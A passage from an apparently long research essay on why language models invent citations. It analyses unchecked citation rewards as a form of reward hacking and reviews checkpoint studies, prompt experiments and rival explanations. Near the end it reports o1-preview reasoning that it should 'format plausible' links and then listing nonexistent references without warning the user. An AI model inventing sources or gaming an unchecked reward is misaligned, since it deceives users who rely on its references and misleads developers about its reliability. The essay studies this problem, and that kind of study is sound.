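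The exponential in m₁ gives extra weight to the highest-scoring answers, so average scores can mislead. Suppose nine in ten inventions look convincing and beat an uncited answer in 60% of votes, while the tenth looks absurd and wins 1%. Voters pick the invention 54% of the time overall. A reward model fitted to those votes would score the convincing inventions 0.41 above the uncited answer and the absurd ones 4.60 below it. The average invention would then score slightly worse than citing nothing, and very gentle optimization would reduce invention. But with *b* at 0.5, m₁ is about 2 and m₀ is 1, so invention grows as convincing references become more common and absurd ones disappear.

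The theorem also applies to citations, because it holds whatever the behaviour is, but the measurements apply only to agreement. Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many prompts, and found that agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then sampled several answers at a time and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more samples increased agreement on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and reduced it on the others. An equivalent test for citations would compare the scores of answers containing an invented source with those of answers stating that they have none.

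Invented citations are harder to fix than replies that agree with the user. A reward model can identify agreement from the text alone, so a developer can train a detector for it and subtract the detector's score from the reward. A detector for invented references would have to look each one up.

### Where the assumptions fail

In practice, rewards also score an answer's content. If the content were equally good whether the model cited a real source, an invented one or none, its score would multiply all three weights by the same factor and cancel out. But the quality may differ. An invented case often comes with an invented holding, which a knowledgeable evaluator might mark down, while an answer that admits to having no source may say less and lose points for that.

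Learned reward models don't treat all references alike either. In tests by Hou and colleagues, AI judges marked down scrambled titles but hardly changed their scores for titles with the wrong links. A penalty for implausible references reduces the reward for clumsy inventions but has little effect on the reward for skilled ones.

The formula also can't create a behaviour that the starting model never shows, since zero times any weight is still zero. Rad and colleagues find the same limit in GRPO, which can only reinforce answers that the model samples. An invented citation with a probability of 0.1% would appear in fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight answers. But supervised fine-tuning can make citing common before any reward applies.

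A more serious problem is that the formula adjusts each answer to each question separately, as if the model could learn the right source for every question. In the table, checking raises real citations on the obscure question from 1% to 8%. Training might achieve that on questions it repeats, but it can't teach a model the sources for questions that weren't in training. The habit of citing from memory or withholding a citation does generalize to those questions.

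If the model can choose only between those two, a citation on the obscure question is real one time in 21. With half of the inventions caught, the model would cite from memory in about 10% of answers, and nearly all of those citations would be invented. The break-even rate rises only slightly, from 33% to 35%. On the familiar question, where five in six remembered citations are real, citing from memory would increase the model's reward even if the checker caught every invention. If a model trained on a mixture of questions can't recognize which ones are obscure, the reward it earns for citing on familiar questions will encourage it to invent citations on the obscure ones.

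Finally, training may never reach the optimum that the formula describes. Zhang and colleagues gave a search agent 1 point for a correct answer and 0.05 for declining to answer. Without earlier training on worked examples, the agent ended up declining 99.9% of questions and got none right. When declining earned nothing, the same agent answered 49% correctly, so it could have learned a far more rewarding strategy. Presumably declining earned a reliable reward from the start, while searching earned one only once the agent had learned to do it well. Similarly, inventing a reference takes one line of text while finding one takes several steps, so early training might settle on invention even where honest citation would eventually earn more.

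### What the argument predicts

Training with an unchecked citation reward should increase the number of citations in a model's answers. An increase is weak evidence of such a reward, because a reward with thorough checks could also cause it, as could training the model to follow instructions.

The rise in invention should be steeper on obscure questions. In the table, the unchecked reward adds 8 percentage points on the familiar question, where the odds of invention grow 2.8-fold, and 43 points on the obscure one, where they grow 6.8-fold. The gap depends on the starting model. If it invented only 2% of the time on the obscure question and still cited a real source 1% of the time, the rise would be 10 points, close to the familiar question's 8. A fair test therefore has to measure the starting rates. Naboulsi measured them and did not find the extra rise he had predicted where the incentive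 to invent was strongest.

The most distinctive prediction is that bad citations will take whatever form the reward leaves unchecked. A reward that counts references should increase invented ones when the model cites from memory. Adding a check on titles should shift the inventions towards real titles with the wrong authors or identifiers, and checking that the whole reference exists should shift them towards real sources that don't support the text. This last shift requires more unsupporting citations than before, not just fewer invented ones. If the questions and the starting model stay the same and only the checker changes, ignorance of the right source can't explain such a shift.

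## Fabrication before and after post-training

The most direct way to find out whether training makes a model invent citations is to compare the model with earlier copies of itself. Companies rarely release them for commercial models, but some developers of open models publish a *checkpoint*, or saved copy, from every stage of training. Naboulsi tested 12 of these checkpoints and later added three more. He preregistered the study in May 2026, publishing his hypotheses and statistical methods before he queried any model. He later listed 14 changes to the plan.

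### Questions, checkpoints and prompts

The 900 questions are split equally among US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each domain, 100 questions call for a well-known work, such as a Supreme Court opinion with at least 100 references to it. Another 100 call for an obscure work with 2 to 49 citations, and the last 100 for a work that doesn't exist. To make sure these last questions had no answer, Naboulsi searched four databases and threw out any candidate whose title was close to a real one. The real works all date from before 2023, so they could have been in every model's pretraining data.

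Naboulsi's main prediction was that, if training rewards invention, fabrication would rise most steeply on the obscure questions, where he thought the incentive to invent was strongest. A model that invents sources only out of ignorance should instead treat obscure and nonexistent works alike, he reasoned, because it can hardly recall one better than the other.

The twelve checkpoints belong to three model families, built on Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo 2 13B. Each family has a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a version after direct preference optimization (DPO) and a final release. The Allen Institute for AI did all the post-training, using a recipe called Tülu 3 for both Llama families.

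Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. One was the question alone. The citation cue added a request for at least two academic citations with authors, year, title, and venue or identifier. The abstention prompt told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The length prompt asked for at least three substantial paragraphs and didn't mention sources.

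The models gave 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. A program looked up every citation in scholarly and legal databases, and an AI judge with web search examined those the program couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation, so answers with no citations counted as clean.

### More citations, in similar proportions

In every family, the share of answers with a fabricated citation rose more than fourfold between the base model and the final release. These figures cover all questions and prompts. The last column is the share of answers with a fabricated citation divided by the share with any citations.

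| Family | Stage | Answers with citations | Answers with a fabrication | Fabrication among answers with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Base | 21.3% | 9.4% | 44% |
| | SFT | 61.5% | 35.6% | 58% |
| | DPO | 79.8% | 51.1% | 64% |
| | Final | 80.3% | 52.8% | 66% |
| Llama 70B | Base | 18.7% | 9.0% | 48% |
| | SFT | 66.6% | 28.5% | 43% |
| | DPO | 84.1% | 40.7% | 48% |
| | Final | 84.2% | 40.7% | 48% |
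| OLMo 13B | Base | 5.3% | 3.3% | 62% |
| | SFT | 54.9% | 34.1% | 62% |
| | DPO | 76.1% | 49.4% | 65% |
| | Final | 76.3% | 48.9% | 64% |

For obscure questions alone, Naboulsi's statistical model estimates that fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. The upper figure is probably too high because the model treats the four stages as equal steps, although fabrication levelled off after DPO. In a direct count of all the answers to obscure questions, about 30% contained a fabrication. Base models gave a quarter of all the answers counted, so the post-trained checkpoints can't have averaged more than about 40%, which is still several times the base models' rate.

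Most of the increase had happened by the end of SFT. Compared with the base models, the odds of a fabrication (the chance that an answer has one divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 10 times as high after SFT, 17 times as high after DPO, and still 17 times as high after the final stage. Naboulsi concludes that the final preference step does not explain the rise. But DPO still added 12 to 16 percentage points in each family, roughly a third of the total increase, and it is the stage where evaluators' preference for citations could take effect.

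The final stage added almost nothing. This is unsurprising for the Llama families, because the reinforcement learning in that stage rewarded skills such as mathematics and following precise instructions, not citing (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, *Tülu 3*, 2024). Lambert, Morrison and colleagues also published their DPO preference data, so a researcher could check whether the preferred answers had more citations than the rejected ones, but Naboulsi doesn't report such a check.

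The table's last column suggests that the models mostly learned to cite more rather than to cite less accurately. OLMo's base model cited something in only 5% of its answers, but 62% of those answers had a fabrication, nearly the same share as after post-training. The larger Llama family's share ended where it started. Only the smaller family's share clearly rose, partly because its answers with citations went from an average of 1.2 citations to 1.8 and so had more chances to include a false one.

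An unchecked citation reward would produce this pattern, because it makes real and invented citations more common by the same factor, but so would any other training that makes a model cite more often. The comparison is also rough, because a base model that cites in one answer out of twenty may do so on an unusual set of questions.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* avoids that problem by requiring every model to cite. It compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-30B, each listing references on 50 computer science topics in a fixed format. When the models gave five references at a time, 5.0% of the base model's references were correct in every detail, compared with 6.8% of the tuned version's. The base model got 57% of titles right, and the tuned version got 55%. This is only one pair of models, but it also suggests that post-training changes how often a model cites much more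 than how accurately it cites.

### No extra rise on obscure questions

Fabrication rose about as steeply on obscure academic questions as on well-known ones, although Naboulsi had predicted a steeper rise on the obscure ones. With each stage of training, the odds of a fabrication grew by a factor of 2.4 on well-known questions. That factor was 1.09 times as large on obscure questions (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21), which is compatible with no difference.

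At first this result was weak evidence. The preregistered plan had 23 checkpoints in six families, but Naboulsi had tested only twelve because of the cost. After seeing the result, he noticed that twelve gave the study a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had planned for, below his own minimum of 80%. He then committed to adding exactly three checkpoints from the original list, whatever they showed, before testing any of them: another post-trained version of Llama 70B, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-72B.

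With fifteen checkpoints, the chance of detecting the effect was 83%, or 69% under the strictest correction for testing several hypotheses. The extra growth factor on obscure questions was 0.93, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.01. A simpler comparison of base and post-trained checkpoints did find a difference, but it was the opposite of the one expected, with fabrication rising less steeply on obscure questions than on well-known ones.

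This is decent evidence against the idea that these models learned to invent sources specifically where they lack real ones. It is weaker evidence against a citation reward, because the three-option calculation showed that such a reward doesn't always produce a much steeper rise on obscure questions.

Ignorance alone doesn't neatly explain the results either. When the prompt contained only the question, 29% of answers to obscure questions contained a fabrication, compared with 55% for questions about nonexistent works. If the models had been equally ignorant in both cases and had nothing else to go on, these rates should have been closer. But the models probably knew some of the obscure works, in which case the two sets of questions weren't as comparable as the design required.

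During training, fabrication also rose more slowly on the unanswerable questions than on the well-known ones. Naboulsi notes that it started high on the unanswerable questions and had less room to rise, but he didn't test that explanation.

### Asking for sources

The strongest result comes from changing only the prompt. In the post-trained checkpoints, the citation cue raised the estimated share of answers with a fabrication from 34% to 74%. A direct count gives a smaller rise, from 39.5% to 68.9%, because the statistical model used for the estimate weights the questions differently. With the three extra checkpoints included, the estimated rise was almost the same, from 35% to 75%.

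By contrast, the three original base models fabricated less often with the cue. The share of answers with a fabrication fell from 7% to zero for OLMo, from 17% to 7% for the smaller Llama and from 23% to 0.2% for the larger one. This was mostly because the models stopped citing altogether. They may have done so because a base model given a prompt that ends in formatting instructions can as easily continue with more instructions as with an answer.

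Qwen2.5-72B, the fourth base model, reacted like a post-trained one, with a rise from 48% to 72%. Naboulsi says he doesn't know why. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. When they gave several base models mathematics questions with no surrounding instructions, the Qwen2.5 models answered every one, while DeepSeek's large base model mostly continued the text. They suspect that Qwen's pretraining text included questions joined to answers, which would make its base models resemble fine-tuned ones. They tested much smaller Qwen models and only on mathematics, so the explanation may not apply here.

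The base models are supposed to show what happens without post-training, but three of them barely answered the request, and the fourth may already have learned to behave like a chatbot. Base and post-trained models did respond very differently to the cue, but much of that difference may reflect whether a model answers questions at all.

#### The length prompt

The length prompt tests whether asking for sources raises fabrication merely by making answers longer. With this prompt, an estimated 45% of answers from the original post-trained checkpoints contained a fabrication, compared with 74% with the citation cue. The difference is 28 percentage points in the corrected analysis and 13 in the analysis Naboulsi had registered.

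The two analyses differ in whether the AI judge rechecked citations that the program had confirmed as real using the databases. Under the registered plan, it did not. But when Naboulsi checked 150 citations by hand, he found that eight of the 20 confirmed ones were fabricated. He therefore had the judge examine 6,852 of the confirmed citations, all in answers that a single changed verdict could turn from clean to fabricated. The judge relabelled 1,836 as fabricated, which changed the score of 1,458 answers.

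This correction could only add fabrications, and the same hand check found that about one in five of the judge's fabrication verdicts was wrong. Answers to the citation cue had an average of 1.64 database-confirmed citations to re-examine, against 1.09 for answers to the length prompt, so they had more chances for a real citation to be wrongly judged fabricated. The true difference is probably between 13 and 28 points. Even a 13-point difference is enough to reject length as the whole explanation for the effect in these models.

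This finding may not hold for commercial models. In Naboulsi's earlier pilot on Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, the length prompt raised the odds of fabrication about sixfold, while the citation cue raised them less than threefold. Before looking at the comparison in the open models, he wrote down that a repeat of this pattern would count against his hypothesis. He revised that rule after reviews pointed out that, under an earlier draft, no result would have counted against the hypothesis.

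#### The number of citations

The cue asks for at least two sources, so it increases fabrication partly by increasing the number of citations. Across all checkpoints, answers with at least one citation averaged 1.3 citations when the prompt was only the question, and about 49% of them contained a fabrication. With the cue, they averaged 2.2 citations, and 78% contained a fabrication. If each citation had stayed as reliable as before and errors were independent, the extra citations alone would have raised the share to about 69%. By this rough estimate, two-thirds of the increase comes from the extra citations and the rest from a higher rate of fabrication per citation.

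Naboulsi's own adjustment also shows that the number of citations plays a large role. Across the fifteen checkpoints, the cue multiplied the odds of fabrication by 6.8 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. When he held the number of citations fixed, this ratio fell to 2.3. He warns against reading 2.3 as the part of the effect independent of quantity, because the cue itself changes how many citations a model gives. A reader who receives two invented sources instead of one is also worse off, even if the chance that each citation is false is unchanged.

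The wording of the cue may have made fabrication more likely on some questions. Across all checkpoints, the cue raised the share of answers with a fabrication from 16% to 45% on questions about well-known works, but only from 55% to 61% on questions about nonexistent works. With the cue, a model that knew the one work a question was about still had to find a second source. The cue also asked for "academic citations" with authors and a venue on legal questions, although a court case has no authors in that sense. The share rose the most on legal questions, from 18% to 54%.

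### Permission to admit uncertainty

Compared with the question alone, the abstention prompt reduced the share of answers with a fabrication from 16% to 11% for well-known works, from 29% to 8% for obscure ones and from 55% to 14% for nonexistent ones. Naboulsi writes that the largest drop was on questions about obscure works, but his figures show it was on questions about nonexistent works. The prompt's effect varied a lot between checkpoints.

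The models also dropped some good citations. The share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%. The share with citations but no known fabrication fell by about two-fifths, from 34% to 21%, while the share with a fabrication fell by two-thirds, from 33% to 11%. So the models were somewhat selective, dropping bad citations more often than good ones.

This makes it hard to blame fabrication on missing knowledge alone. The models knew no more under this prompt than under the others, yet one added sentence made them fabricate far less. Training with a different reward might also change how often they guess, but the result doesn't show that a reward made guessing the default.

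### An artificial evaluator that counts citations

Naboulsi also built a simple preference model to see what an evaluator that never checks sources would favour. Its only inputs were four features of an answer: the number of citations, how well they followed a standard format, how plausible the author names looked, and how plausible the venues looked. He trained it on 14,400 answers from the two Llama families and tested it on 3,600 pairs of OLMo answers, each with one answer from the base model and one from the final release. It chose the final release's answer 86% of the time.

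When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure dropped to 52%. Naboulsi concludes that the preference model rewards quantity and that a convincing appearance adds almost nothing. The data support the first claim better than the second. Only 904 pairs had equal counts, and 856 of those were ties, presumably because neither answer cited anything. The final release won 38 of the remaining 48 pairs, which are far too few to rule out a preference for plausible-looking references.

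It is also easy to read too much into the 86%, because no person or AI judge voted on these answers. The preference model appears to have learned which surface features distinguish post-trained answers from base ones. OLMo's final release cites about 14 times as much as its base model, so citation counts easily tell the two apart. This shows that an evaluator who rewarded citation counts would favour the models that fabricate more. The votes in Search Arena and *SciArena* are much better evidence of whether real evaluators do this.

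In another experiment, Naboulsi trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell fabricated citations from real ones in the final release of the smaller Llama family. When given one fabricated and one real citation from questions it hadn't seen, the probe ranked them correctly about 89% of the time, while a probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. The signals may be very specific, since *Where Fake Citations Are Made* found that a probe for errors in one part of a reference, such as the authors, barely worked on another part. Neither result shows that a model knows a citation is fake.

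### Errors in the scoring

All of these rates depend on the AI judge. In an early sample of 50 citations, the program and the judge together agreed with Naboulsi's labels 96% of the time, compared with 46% for the program alone. But 88% of the citations in that sample were real, so calling every citation real would have agreed with the labels 88% of the time.

The later hand check of 150 citations was a harder test because the sample contained more fabrications. The combined system was right 72% of the time after weighting, compared with 55% for calling every citation real. It caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it called fabricated were fabricated. The missed fabrications and false alarms therefore roughly cancelled out in the total, but they could still affect some prompts or domains more than others. Naboulsi labelled every citation himself, so nobody knows how often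 a second person would have agreed.

The judge also began labelling more citations as fabricated partway through, going from 37% of the first 16,500 to about 49% of the rest, although the mix of citations was nearly the same. Statistical tests found no sign that this shift affected some training stages more than others, but one of the two main tests found a difference between prompts, almost entirely in the abstention prompt. When the judge re-examined 500 of the same citations, its verdicts changed at similar rates for those from before and after the shift. This drift makes the absolute rates unreliable, but it can't easily explain a rise from under 10% to over 40%.

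The judge checked legal citations less thoroughly. It couldn't search CourtListener and often reached a verdict after a single web search. It classified 57% of the legal citations it examined as real, compared with 34% of the academic ones and 27% of the medical ones. One search can confirm that a case name exists without confirming the volume and page cited with it, so the study may undercount invented legal citations.

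The study provides no evidence about unsupporting citations. The original plan had a category for them, and its final count was zero. But the judge was instructed not to assess whether a source supported the claim, so it couldn't have found any.

### Naboulsi's verdict

Naboulsi says that fake citations are consistent with reward hacking, but that the reward may not be the cause. The data don't support a much stronger conclusion, because he never observed or changed the reward in training, the pattern he predicted on obscure questions didn't appear, and models that simply follow instructions could respond to the citation cue in the same way.

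Of the argument's four premises, the study is most relevant to the claim that trained models give unsound citations more often. It strongly supports that claim for invented citations when we measure the share of answers that contain them, but only weakly when we measure how reliable the given citations are. These results apply to open models from 2024 with at most 72 billion parameters and no access to search, and Naboulsi makes no claim about the leading commercial models.

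The study offers little evidence for the premise that evaluators favour citations regardless of support, because its preference model had no votes to learn from. Fabrication rose again during DPO, which is consistent with the premise that optimization rewards fabrication, but the study doesn't show what the DPO data rewarded. It also doesn't settle whether other explanations could account for the whole rise. The length prompt makes one of them unlikely, but the model may still have been imitating the SFT examples or obeying the prompt.

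## Explanations other than the reward

Models could fabricate citations even if no training had rewarded them for citing. They may not know enough real sources, they may copy the habit from example answers, or they may supply citations because the user asked for them. Some researchers also blame reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning, which usually doesn't evaluate citations.

### Rare facts and the cost of saying "I don't know"

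Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining makes plausible false statements likely, and that later training and testing reward guessing. In one example, which is close to a citation, they asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong titles, each with a wrong year.

Their proof compares writing true statements with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. The test for the easier task is half true statements from the training text and half plausible false ones picked at random. The model counts as judging a statement true if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where *E* is the number of plausible false statements. Then

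error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − V/E − δ.

*V* is the number of valid statements, and δ is the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities are from the real frequencies. For references, V/E is tiny because far more false references are possible than real ones, and ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. So if a base model misjudges 15% of the references in such a test, at least about 30% of the references it writes will be wrong.

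Some misjudgments are unavoidable because the facts follow no pattern. A model can't work out which page of the reporter a court case starts on from other details of the case, so it has to memorize the number. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the *singleton rate*, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem probably applies better to page numbers and years than to titles, which are partly predictable from the topic.

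The bound doesn't mean that a finished chatbot must fabricate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions correctly and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated in their sense. Pretraining can therefore explain why the references a model gives from memory are often wrong, but not why it gives them when it could decline.

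To explain that, they turn to grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *c* of being right then earns, on average,

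c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so guessing pays only above 90% confidence. A target of zero is ordinary benchmark grading.

This part of the theory is also about incentives, so it is closely related to the citation-reward explanation. The main difference is that a benchmark gives credit for an uncertain reference only if it is real, while an unchecked citation reward gives credit either way. In the earlier three-option calculation, one remembered citation in 21 was real on the obscure question. Citing from memory there would earn about 0.05 points on average under benchmark grading and a full point under the unchecked reward. With *b* at 0.5, benchmark grading multiplies the odds of citing by 1.1 and the unchecked reward multiplies them by 7.4. But with *b* at 0.001, a common value,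 even benchmark grading would make the model cite almost every time.

The incentives created by a grader who checks citations and one who doesn't should differ most on questions where the model can tell that no real source exists. A guess there earns nothing from the first grader and full marks from the second. As Naboulsi notes, Kalai and colleagues name both ignorance and incentives as causes but don't separate them by experiment.

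### Whether newer models fabricate less

If models fabricate only because they don't know the right source, fabrication should become rarer as they learn more. Early results seemed to fit this prediction. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Walters and Wilder had two OpenAI models write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references, and GPT-4 invented 18%.

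Since then, the decline has continued for some models but not others. Naser asked ten commercial models for references in four academic fields and searched for those references in three databases. The table shows two pairs of older and newer models from the same company. The last column shows how often other works had cited the typical real work each model named.

| Model | Citations given | Confirmed as real | Not confirmed | Share not confirmed | Median times cited |
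|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 4,282 | 3,542 | 45.3% | 743 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 3,149 | 406 | 11.4% | 1,036 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 3,964 | 3,781 | 48.8% | 743 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 2,949 | 3,885 | 56.8% | 362 |

GPT-5-mini looks much better than its predecessor, but it gave about a quarter fewer real citations in response to the same prompts. Greater knowledge alone would have raised that number. Most of the improvement seems to come from leaving out doubtful references and sticking to famous works, and a change in rewards could produce this behavior as easily as a better memory could. Claude Haiku 4.5 may have done worse than Haiku 3.5 partly because it attempted harder references, naming works that were much less famous.

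These rates are probably somewhat too high. Naser counts near matches as fabricated in the main figures, but 71 of the 75 near matches in a sample were real.

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider range. The researchers asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science, and half of the roughly 332,000 references the models gave were invalid. The rate was 14% for DeepSeek V3.1, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. The researchers checked only titles, so a reference with a real title but the wrong authors would count as valid.

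GPT-5's 51% doesn't show that it is worse than GPT-4 was in 2023, because listing 30 references in a narrow field is a different task from writing a short review. Rates for the same model also differ between studies from the same year. DeepSeek V3.1 had a rate of 14% in Xu and colleagues' test and 29% in Naser's, while Llama 4 Maverick had 46% and 34%. Neither study covers the flagship models of late 2026.

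Lack of knowledge explains which references are invalid. In Xu and colleagues' test, the invalid share rose from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025, which few or no training documents could have mentioned. The share also varied by field, from 29% in language processing to 80% in digital libraries.

Turning on web search together with step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect, which suggests that a lack of knowledge was not the whole problem. However, the models may not have used the search results. Aaron Tay, a university librarian, concludes that dedicated academic search tools, which retrieve papers before citing them, almost never invent a reference.

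Naboulsi's models invented sources far less often when the prompt allowed them to express uncertainty, so a lack of knowledge also can't explain why a model without a source invents one instead of saying it has none.

### Copying references the model doesn't know

The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may contain references that the model saw rarely or never in pretraining. Such an example can teach the model that reference, but it can also teach the model to answer similar questions with a plausible author, title and year. This explanation is worth considering because most of the rise in Naboulsi's checkpoints came at the SFT stage.

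*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested the general idea using factual questions that a model had to answer from memory. The experimenters varied how many training examples contained facts the model didn't know. The model learned these examples much more slowly than familiar ones, and as it learned them, its tendency to make things up rose linearly. Stopping training early might therefore prevent much of this increase.

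*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers in its unfamiliar training examples. The model gives confident answers if those examples contain confident answers, but it may learn to answer "I don't know" if they contain that instead.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar overgeneralization, in which Sun and colleagues found that a model trained on new facts gives the new answers much higher probability even in unrelated contexts. The paper also notes that most earlier experiments mixed several kinds of knowledge and tested only questions answered from memory.

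These experiments measured made-up facts rather than references, but the mechanism should apply to both. If it does, a model with more knowledge should pick up less of the habit from the same examples, because fewer of the references will be new to it. After SFT, the larger Llama model in Naboulsi's study did fabricate less often than the smaller one when it cited. But the larger model would also know more sources when answering, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of imitation. A cleaner test would be to remove from the SFT examples every reference the base model can't reproduce, then train again.

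Imitation does not easily explain the further rise during direct preference optimization (DPO), or why the example answers contained so many references. Raters who like citations may have helped choose those answers. If an older chatbot wrote them, the new model could copy habits that the older one learned from a citation reward, without receiving such a reward itself.

### Giving the user what the prompt asks for

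A model that follows instructions will cite when asked, whether or not it knows a suitable source. If this is the whole explanation, citations should mostly disappear when nobody asks for them. Naser gave all ten models the same topics without asking for references and found no formal citations in 3,030 answers.

His software counted a citation only if it had at least two of three features: an author and year, a journal or conference name, and an identifier or page details. It would therefore have missed a bare name and year in brackets. Even so, the result is good evidence that these models did not routinely add full references. A reward for citing in every kind of answer should have produced at least some. A reward that applied only when the user wanted sources could still have affected how the models responded when asked for them.

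Stricter requests also change how answers fail. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) examined 36 academic-style documents written by Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while prompts without such requirements more often led to claims with no support at all. This makes sense, since a document with few references has few to get wrong but can still make claims the model had no basis for. The sample is too small to say much about any one system.

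Zhao and colleagues ran a larger test, with 144 questions, four models and five versions of the prompt. One version told the model to cite only works from a given period, usually the last few years. Under this instruction, the share of references that the checking program could confirm fell from 38% to 12% for Claude Sonnet and from 24% to 2% for GPT-4o. Most of the models' references failed this check, which requires a search, but at most 2.6% of any model's references had dates outside the period, which a reader can see without searching.

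Asking for more references didn't always make them less reliable. When the prompt asked for a literature survey with eight references instead of a paragraph with five, Claude Sonnet's confirmed references rose from 1.9 per answer to 3.8. The smaller Qwen 2.5 model mostly added invented references, and its clearly fabricated ones rose from 2.2 per answer to 4.0. Complying with a request for more references therefore leads to more fabrication when the model knows few sources.

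A request for references is normally a request for real ones, so a model that invents references to match the requested number and date isn't fully obeying it. Training may have taught the model to follow those instructions but not the more important one, that the references be real. Developers often use programs to check whether a model has followed instructions. If such a program gives points for including five references without looking them up, it also rewards unchecked citations.

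### Training models to reason

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer, usually in mathematics or programming. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) argues that this training makes models state more falsehoods, even though it does not involve citations.

When correct answers are rare, the training signal is very noisy. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, the signal's standard deviation is about ten times its average. The model also has to keep its outputs varied enough to find the rare correct answers, which may lead to more false statements along the way. And a model that always gives the same wrong answer always scores zero, so it gets no signal to change.

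An unchecked citation reward would create almost the opposite of the conditions in Li and Ng's theory. Nearly any well-formed reference would earn the reward, so the model would receive it steadily from the start. The theory may explain why reasoning models make more factual errors, but it gives no particular reason to expect them to cite more.

Their experiments compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on three tests of factual accuracy. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used two other tests. Both teams compared DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, with its ordinary model, V3, and got opposite results.

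| Test | Team | DeepSeek-V3 correct | DeepSeek-R1 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Li and Ng | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| HaluEval | Li and Ng | 70.6% | 51.8% |
| HalluQA | Li and Ng | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| SimpleQA | Yao and colleagues | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA | Yao and colleagues | 76.8% | 79.0% |

Part of the disagreement may come from what the tests measure. TruthfulQA's questions are about common misconceptions, while SimpleQA's are about obscure facts. Yao and colleagues also measured accuracy, so a model that guesses more could score higher while stating more falsehoods.

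Li and Ng's results are also mixed. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. The largest drops were in small models trained on R1's answers with SFT and no reinforcement learning. One of these models fell from 37% to 7% on TruthfulQA. Yao and colleagues found that models trained with only SFT or only reinforcement learning mostly became less accurate, while those trained with both became more accurate. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that reasoning models hallucinate substantially more than ordinary ones in long answers, though a reward for accuracy can reduce the rate.

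None of these tests measured citations. The final training stage of the Llama models in Naboulsi's study included reinforcement learning on mathematics, and fabrication hardly changed.

#### Fake links in o1-preview's reasoning

The most suggestive evidence from a reasoning model is in the safety report for o1-preview, an early version of o1. OpenAI (2024) had GPT-4o read the reasoning and answers for about 100,000 artificial prompts and look for deception. It flagged 0.8% of the answers. In 389 cases, or 0.38% of the total, the reasoning contained some evidence that the answer was wrong. OpenAI calls these "intentional hallucinations" and says they mostly occurred when the prompt asked for references that the model couldn't easily check without internet access.

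In the published example, a user asks for more references about brownies. The model writes in its reasoning that it can't retrieve web addresses and "so should format plausible ones". It then lists twelve references that don't exist, without warning the user.

One interpretation is that training rewarded links that looked right because the people or software grading the answers didn't open the links. OpenAI says deceptive behavior could plausibly come from reward hacking during training on human feedback, although its example is a model that becomes too agreeable.

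A milder interpretation is that the model was trying to remember real addresses. Models memorize many web addresses in pretraining, so a model can know a page's address without being able to retrieve the page. "Plausible" can also mean "probably right", and the first fake link names a real baking website. But the phrase "actual or plausible links" in the model's reasoning suggests that it distinguished between the two. Even on the milder interpretation, the model should have warned the user that it hadn't checked the links.

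The count of 389 is uncertain as well. OpenAI's monitor was 92% accurate on a small validation set, but deception was rare in the main test, and wrongly flagging just 0.4% of honest answers would produce about 400 false alarms, roughly the whole count. OpenAI also warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully reflect how it reached its answer.

The finding also doesn't show that training on reasoning made fabrication worse, because OpenAI didn't report how often GPT-4o invented references on the same prompts. On OpenAI's factual tests, o1-preview made fewer false statements than GPT-4o, though some users had the opposite impression.

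### What room is left for a reward

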